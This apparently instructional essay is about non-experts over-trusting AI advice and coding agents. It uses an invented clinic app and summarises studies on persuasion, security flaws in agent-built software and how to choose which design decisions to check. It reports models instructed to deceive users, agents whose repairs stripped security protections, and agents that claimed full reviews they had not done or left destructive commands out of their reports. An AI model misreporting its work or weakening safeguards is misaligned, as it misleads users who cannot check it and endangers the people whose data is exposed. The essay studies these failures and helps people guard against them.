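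Koch's review describes a related effect in two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those in American law school admission tests. In the first, people who could use a language model scored about 3 points above a comparison norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most. That pattern weakened or vanished with the model, because people at all levels overestimated themselves.

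Koch's proposed explanation is that people judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce, even when much of it came from the model. He says researchers still need to repeat the work in coding and workplace decisions. If he is right, an owner who has a working app by the evening may feel she has become a fairly good judge of apps, and may then be too sure of her own opinion when a friend who programs for a living objects.

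### Learning that an adviser is wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tests in four experiments whether users come to notice that a particular adviser is often wrong. The questions had two possible answers and covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. One asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size. Working alone, participants got about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of them with a model that was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to invent facts. The first four conversations gave the model a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

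The first two experiments each used GPT-4.5 and about 125 students, and the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned participants to receive this feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder, because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with the model on the fifth question.

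| Experiment | After four right answers from the model | After four wrong answers from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure participants, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| 2: unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| 3: confident and correct participants, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| 3: confident and correct participants, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Participants who received outcome feedback relied much less on a model that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the track record made no reliable difference, and the apparent reversal in the last row could be chance. In the second experiment, participants without feedback still rated the consistently wrong model as incorrect more often than the consistently right one, but they followed its advice on the fifth question just as readily.

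Outcome feedback also had a downside. In the third experiment, the model argued for a wrong answer in every fifth conversation. Participants who had seen it proved right four times gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of in 67% of cases. They had learned that the model was good, so they relied on it. A user can estimate from a model's record how often its advice will be good, but not whether the next piece of advice will be an exception.

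As in the puzzle study, confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy. In the first experiment, participants' average confidence in their answer to the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where zero meant completely unsure, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. The small fall is unsurprising because the model always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time, so always giving in would have gained nothing on average.

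The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions to persuade. Across all the conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. Most of the people who talked to GPT-5 correctly identified it as an AI, so its persuasiveness didn't depend on their mistaking it for a person. GPT-5 also had this advantage in the first conversation, when no adviser had a track record. The researchers conclude that reliance on language models starts high and that people mostly lose trust in them after seeing errors. If so, the owner will probably rely on the agent at first more than its track record justifies.

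The models were much more persuasive when they could argue for an answer. In the third experiment, some participants received only a message naming the supposedly correct answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them accepted it, while 42% of those who had a conversation came to agree with the model. Flattery early in a conversation was associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers can't say whether it was the cause. The models seldom backed down, so participants rarely got that clue that an answer was false. The models abandoned 8% of the false positions they had to defend and one of 1,467 true ones, and GPT-5 never backed down. An ordinary assistant has no instructions to hold its position, so it probably backs down more often, with or without good reason.

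True answers had some advantage over false ones, but its size depended on how confident participants already were. The researchers pooled conversations in which the model's track record could not affect the comparison. Among people who had been 90% confident in their original answer, the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Among people who had been 50% confident, the difference was about one point. Someone with a well-founded belief notices when a false argument conflicts with it. The clinic owner has no such belief about record protection, which puts her with the participants who found true and false claims about equally persuasive.

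### From test questions to designs

Some differences between the clinic and these experiments make the owner's position worse. In the experiments with feedback, participants learned within minutes exactly which piece of advice had been wrong. Design faults often show late, so her situation is closer to the versions without feedback. Even when a sign of a fault appears, its cause may be unclear. If bookings fall after the app opens, the cause could be the reminders, the page layout, the season or a new competitor.

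She also has advantages that the participants lacked. In the first experiment, conversations with GPT-4.5 lasted little more than a minute on average, and participants weren't allowed to look anything up. The owner can take a week, search for information or try the app before any patient uses it. She has more at stake too, which may make her more careful. But she may be in a hurry. When Shaw and Nave limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle, those participants' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

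Nobody knows the net effect of these differences. The closest evidence from real work is a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, which Koch summarises. In it, 319 people in office and professional jobs described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI's abilities more reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The survey relies on people's accounts of their own thinking and can't establish causes. Workers may also sensibly save their effort for tasks the AI does poorly.

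Character may matter too. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to mislead in Shaw and Nave's pooled results and in the experiments with GPT-4.5. In the pooled puzzle results, people who trusted AI more were easier to mislead. An owner can't do much about her temperament, but she can be aware that a general liking for AI may make her less likely to question it when she should.

### The case for following the model

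One can object that the advisers in these experiments were artificially bad. Shaw and Nave made the model give wrong answers on about half of the puzzles, and the models that argued with students were instructed to deceive them. Participants had used far better versions of these assistants in daily life, so it was reasonable to follow their advice. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice.

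When a model is more accurate than its user, she will usually get more answers right by following it than by overriding it at random. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user working alone would get 45 of 100 questions right and the model would get 85 right. If she always follows the model, she gets 85. If she is sceptical and replaces its answers with her own on 20 questions picked at random, she keeps on average 68 of its right answers and adds 9 of her own, for a total of 77, eight fewer than if she had always followed it.

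Now suppose she is somewhat better than chance at spotting the model's errors, and the 20 questions she doubts include 10 of its 15 errors. If she still answers those 20 herself, she gets 84 right, because her own answers are so often wrong. If a reliable expert answers them instead, she gets 95. If her doubts were random, the expert would bring her only to 88.

| What the user does with the model's 100 answers | Right answers |
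|---|---|
| Follows all of them | 85 |
| Replaces 20 random ones with her own answers | 77 |
| Replaces the 20 she doubts most with her own answers | 84 |
| Has an expert answer 20 random ones | 88 |
| Has an expert answer the 20 she doubts most | 95 |

The third row resembles the results of Steyvers and colleagues' study. Participants agreed with the model in 82% of their answers to the multiple-choice questions. When they overrode it, the model was right only 39% of the time, compared with about 50% overall, so they had some sense of where it was weak. But their own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with the model.

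Rejecting a good model's advice is also more likely to be a mistake, because most of that advice is correct. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants who consulted the model rejected 20.2% of its wrong advice and 7.3% of its correct advice. If those rates applied to a model that is right 85% of the time, a user would reject about nine pieces of advice in 100, and six of those nine would be correct.

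The objection therefore shows that following a model is not in itself a failure of judgement, but it does less to explain the changes in confidence. In the study by Li and colleagues, the classifier was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence matched that accuracy. People's confidence in their own guesses still rose or fell towards the classifier's level, while their accuracy stayed the same. A bad adviser is also more realistic than it sounds, since most of the steps that coding agents reported as complete without reservation in the hard programming tests by Zeng and colleagues had failed.

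The calculation also assumes that the user knows how accurate the model is on the kind of question she is asking, but the owner doesn't. The agent may be right about page layouts 95% of the time and about protecting medical records 60% of the time, and she couldn't tell this from its answers. Because the calculation counts every right answer equally, even though a leak of patients' records is far worse than a poor page layout, the policy with the most right answers could still be the wrong one for her.

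A general warning to be careful doesn't solve this. The students who argued with GPT-4.5 had read that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically about its advice. Those who were unsure and got no feedback still followed the advice about nine times in ten.

In their third study, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the model, the share of wrong advice they rejected rose from 20% to 42%, while the share of right advice they followed rose from 88% to 92%. Greater suspicion alone would have lowered the second figure, so these participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice, and because they received both money and feedback, we can't tell how much each one helped. If the clinic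 owner only trusts the agent less, she will doubt the page layout as much as the record protection, and she still won't know which to have checked.

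## Where plausible designs fail without the user noticing

Two of the four choices in the clinic's app are unsafe. Anyone with a little technical knowledge can bypass the checks that protect the patient records in (b), and the backups in (c) could put every patient's notes on the public internet. The owner could use the app for months without seeing a sign of either fault.

Faults like these are common in software that coding agents build. The best evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who audited live applications and worked out how the faults got in.

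### An audit of 200 live applications

The researchers searched GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, for projects with traces of Claude Code, a coding agent that users direct by typing instructions, or Lovable, a platform that builds whole apps from descriptions. They found 74,800 projects. After dropping trivial and poorly documented ones, they kept only projects in which AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of all later work. That left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. Of these, 984 had a working public version, and the researchers drew 200 of them at random.

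Two AI auditing tools each examined every app using two sets of security instructions. The researchers merged the overlapping reports into 2,125 suspected flaws, and another agent tried harmless attacks on the live sites. Two of the researchers then reviewed what remained and counted a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 of the suspected flaws, a little over half.

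The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 apps (91%), and the median among those 182 was six. They rated 65.8% of the flaws critical or high in severity and 9.4% low. The most common flaw was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they have no right to and affected 64% of the apps. Small apps had fewer flaws than large ones but more per thousand lines of code, so an owner can't assume that a simple app is safe.

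These figures cover only open-source web applications built with two tools, and a clinic's private app might be better or worse. Claude Code also audited apps it had built, so it could have overlooked its own habitual mistakes. To test for this, two outside security researchers examined 20 of the apps without seeing the reports and found nothing new. With only 20 apps, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

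The audit had no comparison group of human-written apps, so it can't show that agents build less secure apps than programmers do. It also counted vulnerabilities rather than break-ins. These limits are little reassurance to the clinic owner, because she needs to know whether her app is safe enough for medical records.

### How the flaws got in

For each flaw, two researchers read the faulty code, the comments around it and the history of changes. They arrived at eight causes.

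| Cause | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Share critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security rule that the request did not mention | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| A design made for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
| A protection added in one place but not in others | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| A repair that removed a protection | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| A step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| An unfinished task that nobody returned to | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |
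| A false technical assumption | 13 | 1.1% | not reported |
| An unsafe instruction | 9 | 0.8% | 100% |

The first row covers unstated requirements, such as hashing passwords. Security specialists know these rules so well that they rarely need to state them. In another example from the audit, an app put text from an outside service into a web page without escaping it. Escaping makes the browser treat text as text and not as instructions. Without it, if an attacker slips code into the text, the visitor's browser will run it. With ordinary text, though, the page looks the same whether or not the app escapes it.

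A design made for a demonstration can work without being meant to protect anything. One app stored access tokens, which are digital keys to a user's account on another service, in the browser after passing them through a function named "encrypt". The function only rewrote the tokens in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and a comment in the code described it as suitable for a demo. Users could log in and the connection worked, so the app did everything its owner had asked to see. Even someone who glanced at the code might have found the function's name reassuring.

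Repairs can remove protections because a protection may look like a fault to the user, since both can stop her from doing what she wants. In one project, logging in through an outside service kept producing an error. The repair added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. A user who had spent an hour on the error would probably have been delighted to get past it, but anyone who found the username and password could now log in too.

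The remaining causes also leave an app looking finished. One agent wrote a check for a new part of an app but left 11 older parts open. Another app's login page had a note in its code to add the password check later, and nobody did, so anyone could get in by typing a registered email address. The owner would have noticed only if she had mistyped her own password and still got in. A third app called an encryption function that does not exist, and its error handling let it keep storing secrets without effective encryption. In a fourth, the agent hid the key to a paid AI service with a simple letter-shifting code, an unsafe design that the instruction file had specified.

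The researchers classified these causes from what remained in the project, so they attributed a flaw to an unsafe request only if the request had left a trace. Users may therefore have asked for more flaws than the nine attributed to their requests. When they had newer agents redo some of the tasks, no choice of model or prompt removed every flaw.

Much of the pattern follows from how people build these apps. A vibe coder runs the app, sees what is broken and asks the agent to fix it. Within a few rounds, this fixes faults that stop a button from working, but it leaves faults that have no visible effect. Deng and colleagues make this point about false technical assumptions, many of which break the app and so get corrected, and it applies to the other causes too. By the time the app works smoothly, most of the remaining faults are ones its owner can't see, and another week of ordinary use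 will not reveal them.

### What is wrong with the clinic's app

Choice (b) breaks the unstated rule that the server must decide who may see what. When a patient opens her notes, the page requests, say, record 212, and the server sends it without checking who made the request. The code in the browser runs its checks only after the record has arrived.

But the visitor controls everything that runs in the browser. Common browsers include a panel that lists the requests a page sends. A patient can copy the request for record 212, change the number to 213 and send it again, and the server will return another patient's notes. A short program could collect every record in the clinic this way. The server has to check each request before it sends anything, because visitors can't alter the code that runs on the server.

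The owner could test the app sensibly and still miss this. Suppose she logs in as an invented patient and sees that patient's notes. She logs out and can no longer open the same page. She then logs in as a second invented patient and can't find the first one's notes. All three results are correct, but she reached the records through the app's own pages each time, and those pages contain the checks, which an attacker would avoid by not using the pages.

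One of the live apps in the audit belonged to a healthcare provider, and its broken access control exposed a large volume of customer information.

Choice (c) depends on a step that the agent left to the user. Many people keep a project folder under Git, a program that records every version of the files, and upload the folder to GitHub. The user has to list the files that Git should leave out. If the backups aren't listed, each night's copy of the patient database can be uploaded with the program code, and anyone can read the records if the project is public. Deleting the file afterwards isn't enough, because Git keeps the old versions.

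Deng and colleagues found almost exactly this in a live app. The app exported its database into backup files and relied on the user to exclude them from uploads. The user uploaded everything to a public project, including people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. An experienced developer would probably have excluded the files out of habit. The researchers describe a mismatch of responsibility, in which the agent does most of the design work but leaves security and maintenance to a person who may not know those jobs exist.

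The app also writes the backups into the folder that holds its own code, which is probably on the same server as the database. If that server's disk fails, the clinic loses both the records and the backups.

Here too the owner sees only good signs. A new backup file appears every morning, and the files get larger as the clinic takes on patients. The agent correctly told her that backups run automatically. Choices (a) and (d) don't have this kind of fault.

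### Knowing about risk and finding a fault

Many non-experts already know that AI-generated software can be unreliable. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. In all three groups, the median answer was "agree" to the statement that AI-generated code is useful for quick prototypes but often flawed.

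The groups differed more in what they did when something went wrong. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of looking for the fault themselves. They were also more likely to say they gave up because they couldn't understand the code, with a median agreement of 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for novices and 2 for professionals. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only non-developers said they never did.

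The researchers call this a perception–action gap, and they present it as a hypothesis because they measured what people reported rather than what they did. Five of the seven checking habits in the main list showed no reliable difference between groups, including how carefully people said they tested or reviewed the code. The similar answers about testing may be misleading, since a clinic owner who tests carefully probably clicks through every page, while a programmer may read the code and try to break it.

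Practice seemed to matter more than job title. The differences between the three groups were no longer statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for how long and how often people had been coding. People who spent more time coding without AI said they checked AI-generated code more often. Nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI, so they got little of the practice associated with checking.

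The survey's questions covered general worries, such as whether the code is fragile, but not specific dangers, such as a missing check on the server. An owner can agree that AI-generated code is risky without knowing what to look for in her own app.

Some knowledge of how language models work may make people a little warier. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at one British university. Those who said they understood the models rated their trust at 3.06 out of 5, against 3.35 for the others. The difference barely reached statistical significance, and computer science students trusted ChatGPT about as much as other students did. People also can't locate a fault through wariness alone.

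*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) drew 132 descriptions of how practitioners checked AI-written code from 101 blog posts, forum discussions and articles. In 36% of these, people skipped testing and review, often because the program ran without errors. In 18% they trusted the code without checking it, and in 10% they asked the AI to check its own work. Another 29% described careful testing or editing by hand.

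These are shares of descriptions, not people, and they probably overstate the neglect, because the researchers were looking for vibe coding and left out accounts of experienced developers who had reviewed everything properly. The accounts they included still show why asking the AI to check its own work can give false comfort. If the agent built the clinic's app without a check on the server because it never considered one, it may not consider one when it reviews the app either.

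### Experiments on insecure code and confidence

In the best-known experiment on this subject, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five short security tasks. Thirty-three participants had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could use the internet.

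The group with the assistant wrote fewer secure solutions on four of the five tasks. Only 3% of the people with the assistant securely added a digital signature to a message, which lets the recipient verify who sent it, compared with 21% of those without it. For a task that involved adding a name and an age to a database, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 50% of those without it. Yet on every task, the people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the people without it rated theirs.

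Some participants behaved as a non-expert might. One took the assistant's code, found that it wouldn't run, added the missing part, wrote tests and submitted the answer when the tests passed. The tests checked whether the code produced a signature, but not whether the signature was secure. Another participant, unsure about a technical detail, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

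The samples were small. On the signing task, 3% was one person out of 33 and 21% was three out of 14. Across all the tasks combined, after adjusting for experience, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Later studies have mostly not confirmed that AI assistance makes programmers' code less secure. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 developers to build part of a small web app in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one the paid version. The researchers checked every submission for five common weaknesses and found no significant difference between the groups. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, with or without AI. The study was large enough to detect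 a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

Jost and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments. In one, by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students introduced security bugs at similar rates whether or not they had an AI assistant. In the other, by Asare and colleagues, 25 people wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on the harder of two problems.

The finding of misplaced confidence has held up better, but the confidence doesn't seem to depend on the AI. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested programmers on two security tasks with and without Copilot. No solution in either group was fully secure, although the participants knew that the researchers would assess security. Most still expressed confidence in their code. On one task, three people without Copilot and one with it recognised that their code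 was insecure. On the other, five people without Copilot and two with it did. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these judgements.

So people who can program often fail to notice that their own code is insecure. The clinic owner has even less to go on, because she did not write the code and can't read it. The comparison with unaided programmers also fits her case poorly, because without the agent she would probably have bought a booking app or kept using the telephone rather than written an app herself.

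### What the reasons leave out

The agent's reasons may not alert the owner to a weak choice. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of model-written rationales with experts' reasons suggests that missing arguments are a larger part of the problem than false statements. The published figures imply that, when simply asked for a rationale, the average model missed about 74 of the experts' 198 arguments and added about 14 misleading ones.

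The gaps were also one-sided, because only 16% of the rationales from plain requests discussed any weakness of the decision. One rationale, for instance, was that running parts of a program as separate processes would use the computer's resources more efficiently, with no mention of the extra work of passing data between them. When the researchers explicitly asked for disadvantages as well as advantages, the rationale included that extra work and its conclusion was more accurate.

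An omission is harder for a non-expert to catch than a false claim. She can look up a claim, but she won't notice that the agent left out where the backups go unless she already knows that this matters.

Reasons can also be complete and correct in general but fit the user's situation badly. Suppose the agent stores the records with a large company abroad because the service is cheap, fast and reliable. All three reasons may be true, but the choice is still wrong if the clinic's country requires health records to stay within its borders. The agent may never have learned which country the clinic is in.

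The evidence for this view has two weaknesses. The models are old, with training data ending in April 2023 or earlier, and the decisions they explained were presumably mostly sound, because Zhou and colleagues chose ones that human experts proposed and other developers accepted. A model rarely needs a false argument to defend a sound decision, but it may need one more often to defend a bad one. In the clinic's app, the claim in (b) that patient records are secure is false, while the claim in (c) that backups run automatically is true but leaves out everything the owner needed to know.

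### The same pattern in other designs

These measurements all come from software, so the percentages do not apply to business plans or research studies. The same problem can arise wherever an unsound design can still produce a convincing result.

In another invented example, the clinic owner asks a model to design a small study of a new exercise programme for back pain. The model proposes that 40 patients rate their pain from 0 to 10 when they join and again six weeks later. It supplies a questionnaire, a timetable and a method for analysing the scores. The average pain score then falls from 7 to 4, and the chart looks impressive.

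The design has no comparison group. People tend to seek treatment when their pain is at its worst, and much back pain then eases with or without treatment. If pain had also fallen from 7 to 4 in similar patients who did not follow the programme, the programme would have achieved nothing. The owner's chart of her 40 patients would look the same whether or not the programme worked. Like the check on the server, the comparison group is a requirement that nobody stated, and she could run the whole study without discovering that she had missed it.

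## Deciding which design choices to check

The clinic owner can't have every choice in her app checked, and her sense of which ones are doubtful is a poor guide. But whether a choice is worth checking depends largely on her clinic and patients, which she knows better than the coding agent does. She can have the agent list its decisions, sort them by the consequences of failure, and compare what each check would save with what it would cost. The evidence about such lists comes from software, but the sorting and arithmetic are ordinary reasoning about risk that she could also apply to a study or a business plan.

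### Listing the decisions

The agent reported four choices, but it also decided how long a patient stays logged in, how late she can cancel, and what happens to her records when she leaves the clinic. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues warn in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) that agents silently fill in such details when a request leaves them open. Professionals in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) likewise complained that agents don't present the other options or the assumptions behind their code.

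The owner should therefore ask for all of it in writing. Her request might read: "List every choice you made that my instructions did not settle, including the standard defaults. Explain each one in words a patient would understand, and say what it assumes about my clinic." She can judge the assumptions best. For example, the agent may have assumed that every receptionist has a separate login, when she knows that two of them share one.

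Two small experiments suggest that such a list helps. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a side panel that shows choices an agent has made without instructions, such as the formula for how many dishes a shared dinner needs. The 16 participants, who were building small web apps or making video clips, noticed decisions they had never specified and would otherwise have found only in the finished product. Although all of them had experience with the kind of task, they had to work to understand some of the panel's suggestions. In an earlier interview, another user who couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing said, "I basically trust it." A list full of technical terms could likewise leave the clinic owner trusting the agent without being able to evaluate its choices.

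Kasibatla and colleagues built a tool called Aporia, which asks yes-or-no questions about a design, keeps the answers in a list the user can edit, and writes tests for each answer. Fourteen programmers added two features to a website that manages conference papers, one with Aporia and one with Claude Code. Afterwards they described from memory the rules their software followed. Of the rules they described, 12.1% contradicted the code when they had used Claude Code, compared with 4.7% when they had used Aporia. One participant believed that outsiders "can see nothing", but outsiders could open the papers because the code had no access check on the PDF files, a fault the clinic's server also has.

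These participants could program, and Aporia did more than keep a list, so we can't tell how much a list alone would help a non-expert. In early trials, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, so the researchers settled on five at a time. The owner could go through her list in similar batches.

### Sorting by cost, reversibility and visibility

For each decision on the list, the owner asks three questions:

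- What would a failure cost, and who would bear it?
- Can she undo the choice later, and at what price?
- Would a failure show itself in time?

It matters who would be harmed, because she gets most of the benefit of a cheap app, while her patients would suffer much of the harm from a leak.

In Amazon's shareholder letter for 2015, its founder Jeff Bezos compares irreversible decisions to one-way doors and says people should make them slowly and after consultation. He says most decisions are two-way doors, which people can go back through if they dislike the result, so a capable person or a small group should make them quickly. He was mainly worried about large companies that use the slow process for everything and stop experimenting. His successor, Andy Jassy, repeats the distinction in the letter for 2024 and calls two-way decisions "the vast majority". Neither letter offers data on how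 well this management advice works.

Undoing a choice doesn't necessarily undo its effects, so the image of a door can mislead the clinic owner. Choice (b) looks like a two-way door because a programmer might move the record checks to the server in an afternoon, but that won't retrieve any notes a stranger has already copied.

Choices also tend to become harder to undo over time. Changing how the app stores its records is easy before it has any, but after a year it holds thousands and other parts of the app depend on the old arrangement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains. The researchers blame mistakes that the agents failed to notice and then built on. Agent code that the researchers had verified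 was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. It therefore makes sense to check the decisions that other decisions depend on before the agent adds more features.

Delaying an irreversible commitment can be valuable if the person learns something in the meantime. Economists call this benefit *quasi-option value*, an idea the OECD traces to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. The owner could open the booking calendar on Monday and hold back the treatment notes until someone has examined how the app protects them. If she waited a month without anyone examining this, the risk would be much the same.

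To judge whether she would notice a failure, she can imagine the choice is faulty and ask what she would see next month. If the layout is confusing, patients will phone to ask how to book, but if the record protection is faulty, she will probably see nothing. She must also notice the failure early enough to act on it, and she would discover a bad backup only when it was too late to make a good one.

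If a failure would do little harm, be easy to undo and be noticed quickly, she can accept the choice and watch for problems. Watching works better if she picks a specific sign of failure and a date to check for it. For example, she might decide to change the layout if more than three patients phone in the first week because they can't find the booking button.

### When a check is worth its price

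For the other choices she can estimate whether a check would save more than it costs. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the choice has a flaw, *d* is the chance that the check finds the flaw if there is one, *L* is the loss that finding it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the check, including any delay. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check that finds the flaw with probability d reduces this to p × (1 − d) × L, provided someone then repairs the flaw, so the expected saving is p × d × L. If a flaw shows itself quickly and is easy to fix, L includes only what the owner would lose before fixing it.

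Suppose there is a 25% chance that the app fails to protect patient records. A programmer would charge $500 to review the protection and would have a 60% chance of finding such a flaw. A leak would cost $40,000 in legal advice, letters to patients and lost business. The expected saving is 0.25 × 0.6 × $40,000 = $6,000, or 12 times the price of the review, so the review is worth buying. All the figures for the clinic are invented.

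Suppose there is also a 25% chance that the page layout confuses patients. She could spend $25 worth of her time watching a few of them use it, which would have a 90% chance of revealing the problem. If the layout is confusing and she doesn't find out this way, she will lose about $100 in bookings before she notices and changes the page. The expected saving from the test is 0.25 × 0.9 × $100 = $22.50, slightly less than the $25, so she should accept the layout without testing it and watch for problems afterward. The decision is close, so the wrong choice would cost her only a few dollars on average.

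The layout and the records are equally likely to have a flaw, and the check on the layout is more reliable. The records are still worth checking because the possible loss is 400 times as large.

The rule rests on an older idea from software engineering called *risk exposure*, which is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. Boehm (1991), in *Software Risk Management*, illustrates it with a $20 million satellite experiment whose software has a 40% chance of a fatal error, so the expected loss is $8 million. An independent review would cost $500,000 and cut the chance of an error to 4%, for a total expected cost of $1.3 million, which is $6.7 million less than doing nothing. But the manager could also help the team adopt better methods at no extra cost, which would cut the chance to 10% and the expected loss to $2 million. Compared with that option, the review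 saves only $0.7 million.

A check that passes the rule may still not be the best way to reduce the risk. The clinic owner could leave treatment notes out of the app and keep giving them to patients on paper, which would remove most of the possible loss without a review.

### When the owner doesn't know p or L

A non-expert can't reliably know that p is 25% or that L is $40,000. Boehm admits that even professionals struggle to estimate these numbers, but a non-expert often doesn't need exact ones. She can divide c by d × L to find how likely a flaw would have to be for the check to pay for itself. For the record protection, this is $500 ÷ (0.6 × $40,000), or about 2%, so she only has to decide whether a flaw is more likely than that.

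Published failure rates can help with that. The audit by Deng and colleagues found at least one flaw in 91% of the apps, and broken access control was among the main problems. Her app could be far safer than those and still have a well over 2% chance of a flaw. Such rates are most useful when they come from similar products, but they usually describe a whole app rather than one design choice.

To estimate the loss, she can describe the worst case in plain words: "A stranger posts 900 patients' treatment notes online, and I have to write to every one of them." She can then see that the loss is nearer to tens of thousands of dollars than to hundreds, even without an exact figure. Such a leak is plausible, since Deng and colleagues cite an official security record from 2025 about sites built with Lovable whose weak database rules let attackers read users' data without logging in.

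If she can't estimate the losses in money, she can rate likelihood and loss from 0 to 10 and multiply the two, as Boehm does for the satellite software. In his example, some errors are very likely but rank near the bottom because they would only cause extra work. He considers two faults in the monitoring software equally likely, but reporting a safe condition as unsafe scores 15, while reporting an unsafe condition as safe scores 45. He doesn't explain the difference, but presumably someone would check a condition reported as unsafe and not one reported as safe.

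Boehm also uses ranges, such as a rating of 4 to 8 for the chance that one safety feature will slow the satellite software too much. That range puts the risk anywhere from moderate to the top of the list. In such cases, he recommends spending a little to find out more, for instance by building a small trial version. If the owner's lowest and highest guesses lead to the same decision, she can stop estimating.

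### Fixed triggers for checking

The rule is least reliable when the owner badly underestimates a loss. If she thinks a leak would mean a few angry phone calls worth $300, the expected saving from the review falls to $45 and she won't pay $500 for it. To guard against this, she should check a choice whatever the arithmetic suggests if it involves any of the following:

- other people's data
- money, such as payments or charges that could grow without limit
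- anyone's health
- a legal duty
- a serious effect that she cannot undo.

These five triggers are based on judgement, and no experiment shows that they are the right ones. They are easier to apply than the rule, because the owner can recognise patients' data or a legal duty without knowing how the software works. If a trigger applies, she should check the choice, but the check need not be expensive. The table shows how the sorting and the triggers apply to the clinic's four choices.

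| Choice | Cost of failure | Can she undo it? | Would she notice in time? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Page layout | A few lost bookings | Yes, in an hour | Yes, patients would phone | Accept and watch |
| (b) Record protection | Strangers read patients' notes | The code, yes; a leak, no | No | Check before any patient uses the app |
| (c) Backups | Notes leak, or the clinic loses every record | The file location, yes; a leak or a loss, no | No | Check before any patient uses the app |
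| (d) Reminders | Missed appointments or a large bill | Yes, but the company already has the phone numbers | Usually, from patients or the bill | Check what the app sends and set a spending limit, then watch |

The reminders involve other people's data and money, so they need a check, but a short one is enough. She can read a message, find out what else the company receives, and ask for a monthly limit on charges.

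The triggers also apply to her study of the back-pain programme, which involves patients' health and data. Leaving out a comparison group is also partly irreversible, because once the six weeks are over, she can't go back and ask untreated patients how much pain they were in at the start.

### When the list leaves something out

The owner can only sort the decisions on the list, and agents leave things out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their recorded actions in 5,851 real programming sessions. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave out most actions, and some, such as opening a file, aren't design decisions, so this figure doesn't measure how many design decisions go unreported. The reports covered about as much in sessions that later needed human correction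 as in the others, so a fuller report isn't a sign of sounder work.

Asking the agent to go back over everything may not produce a complete list either. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent claimed a full review in its final report or failed to disclose the gap.

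Some products omit more than others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared agents' final messages with logs of the commands they had run. The researchers looked for serious mismatches, such as a destructive command that the message never mentioned. Five of Gemini CLI's 18 runs had a serious mismatch, as did two of Claude Code's runs. Most of the 14 setups they tested had none.

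The owner can find omissions by comparing the list with something the agent didn't write. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study, proposes such a measure. The researchers will identify the outside software libraries an agent used and calculate the share it named in its reply. They expect agents to leave some out even when told to name them all.

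The owner can do much the same with the accounts she had to open, the bills she receives and the people who can log in. If the app depends on five outside companies and the list names four, she knows which one to ask about. She can also follow one patient's notes from when someone types them to when someone deletes them. The list should cover where the app stores and copies the notes and who can see them at each stage. Following the notes would show her that the agent told her how often the backups run but not where they go.

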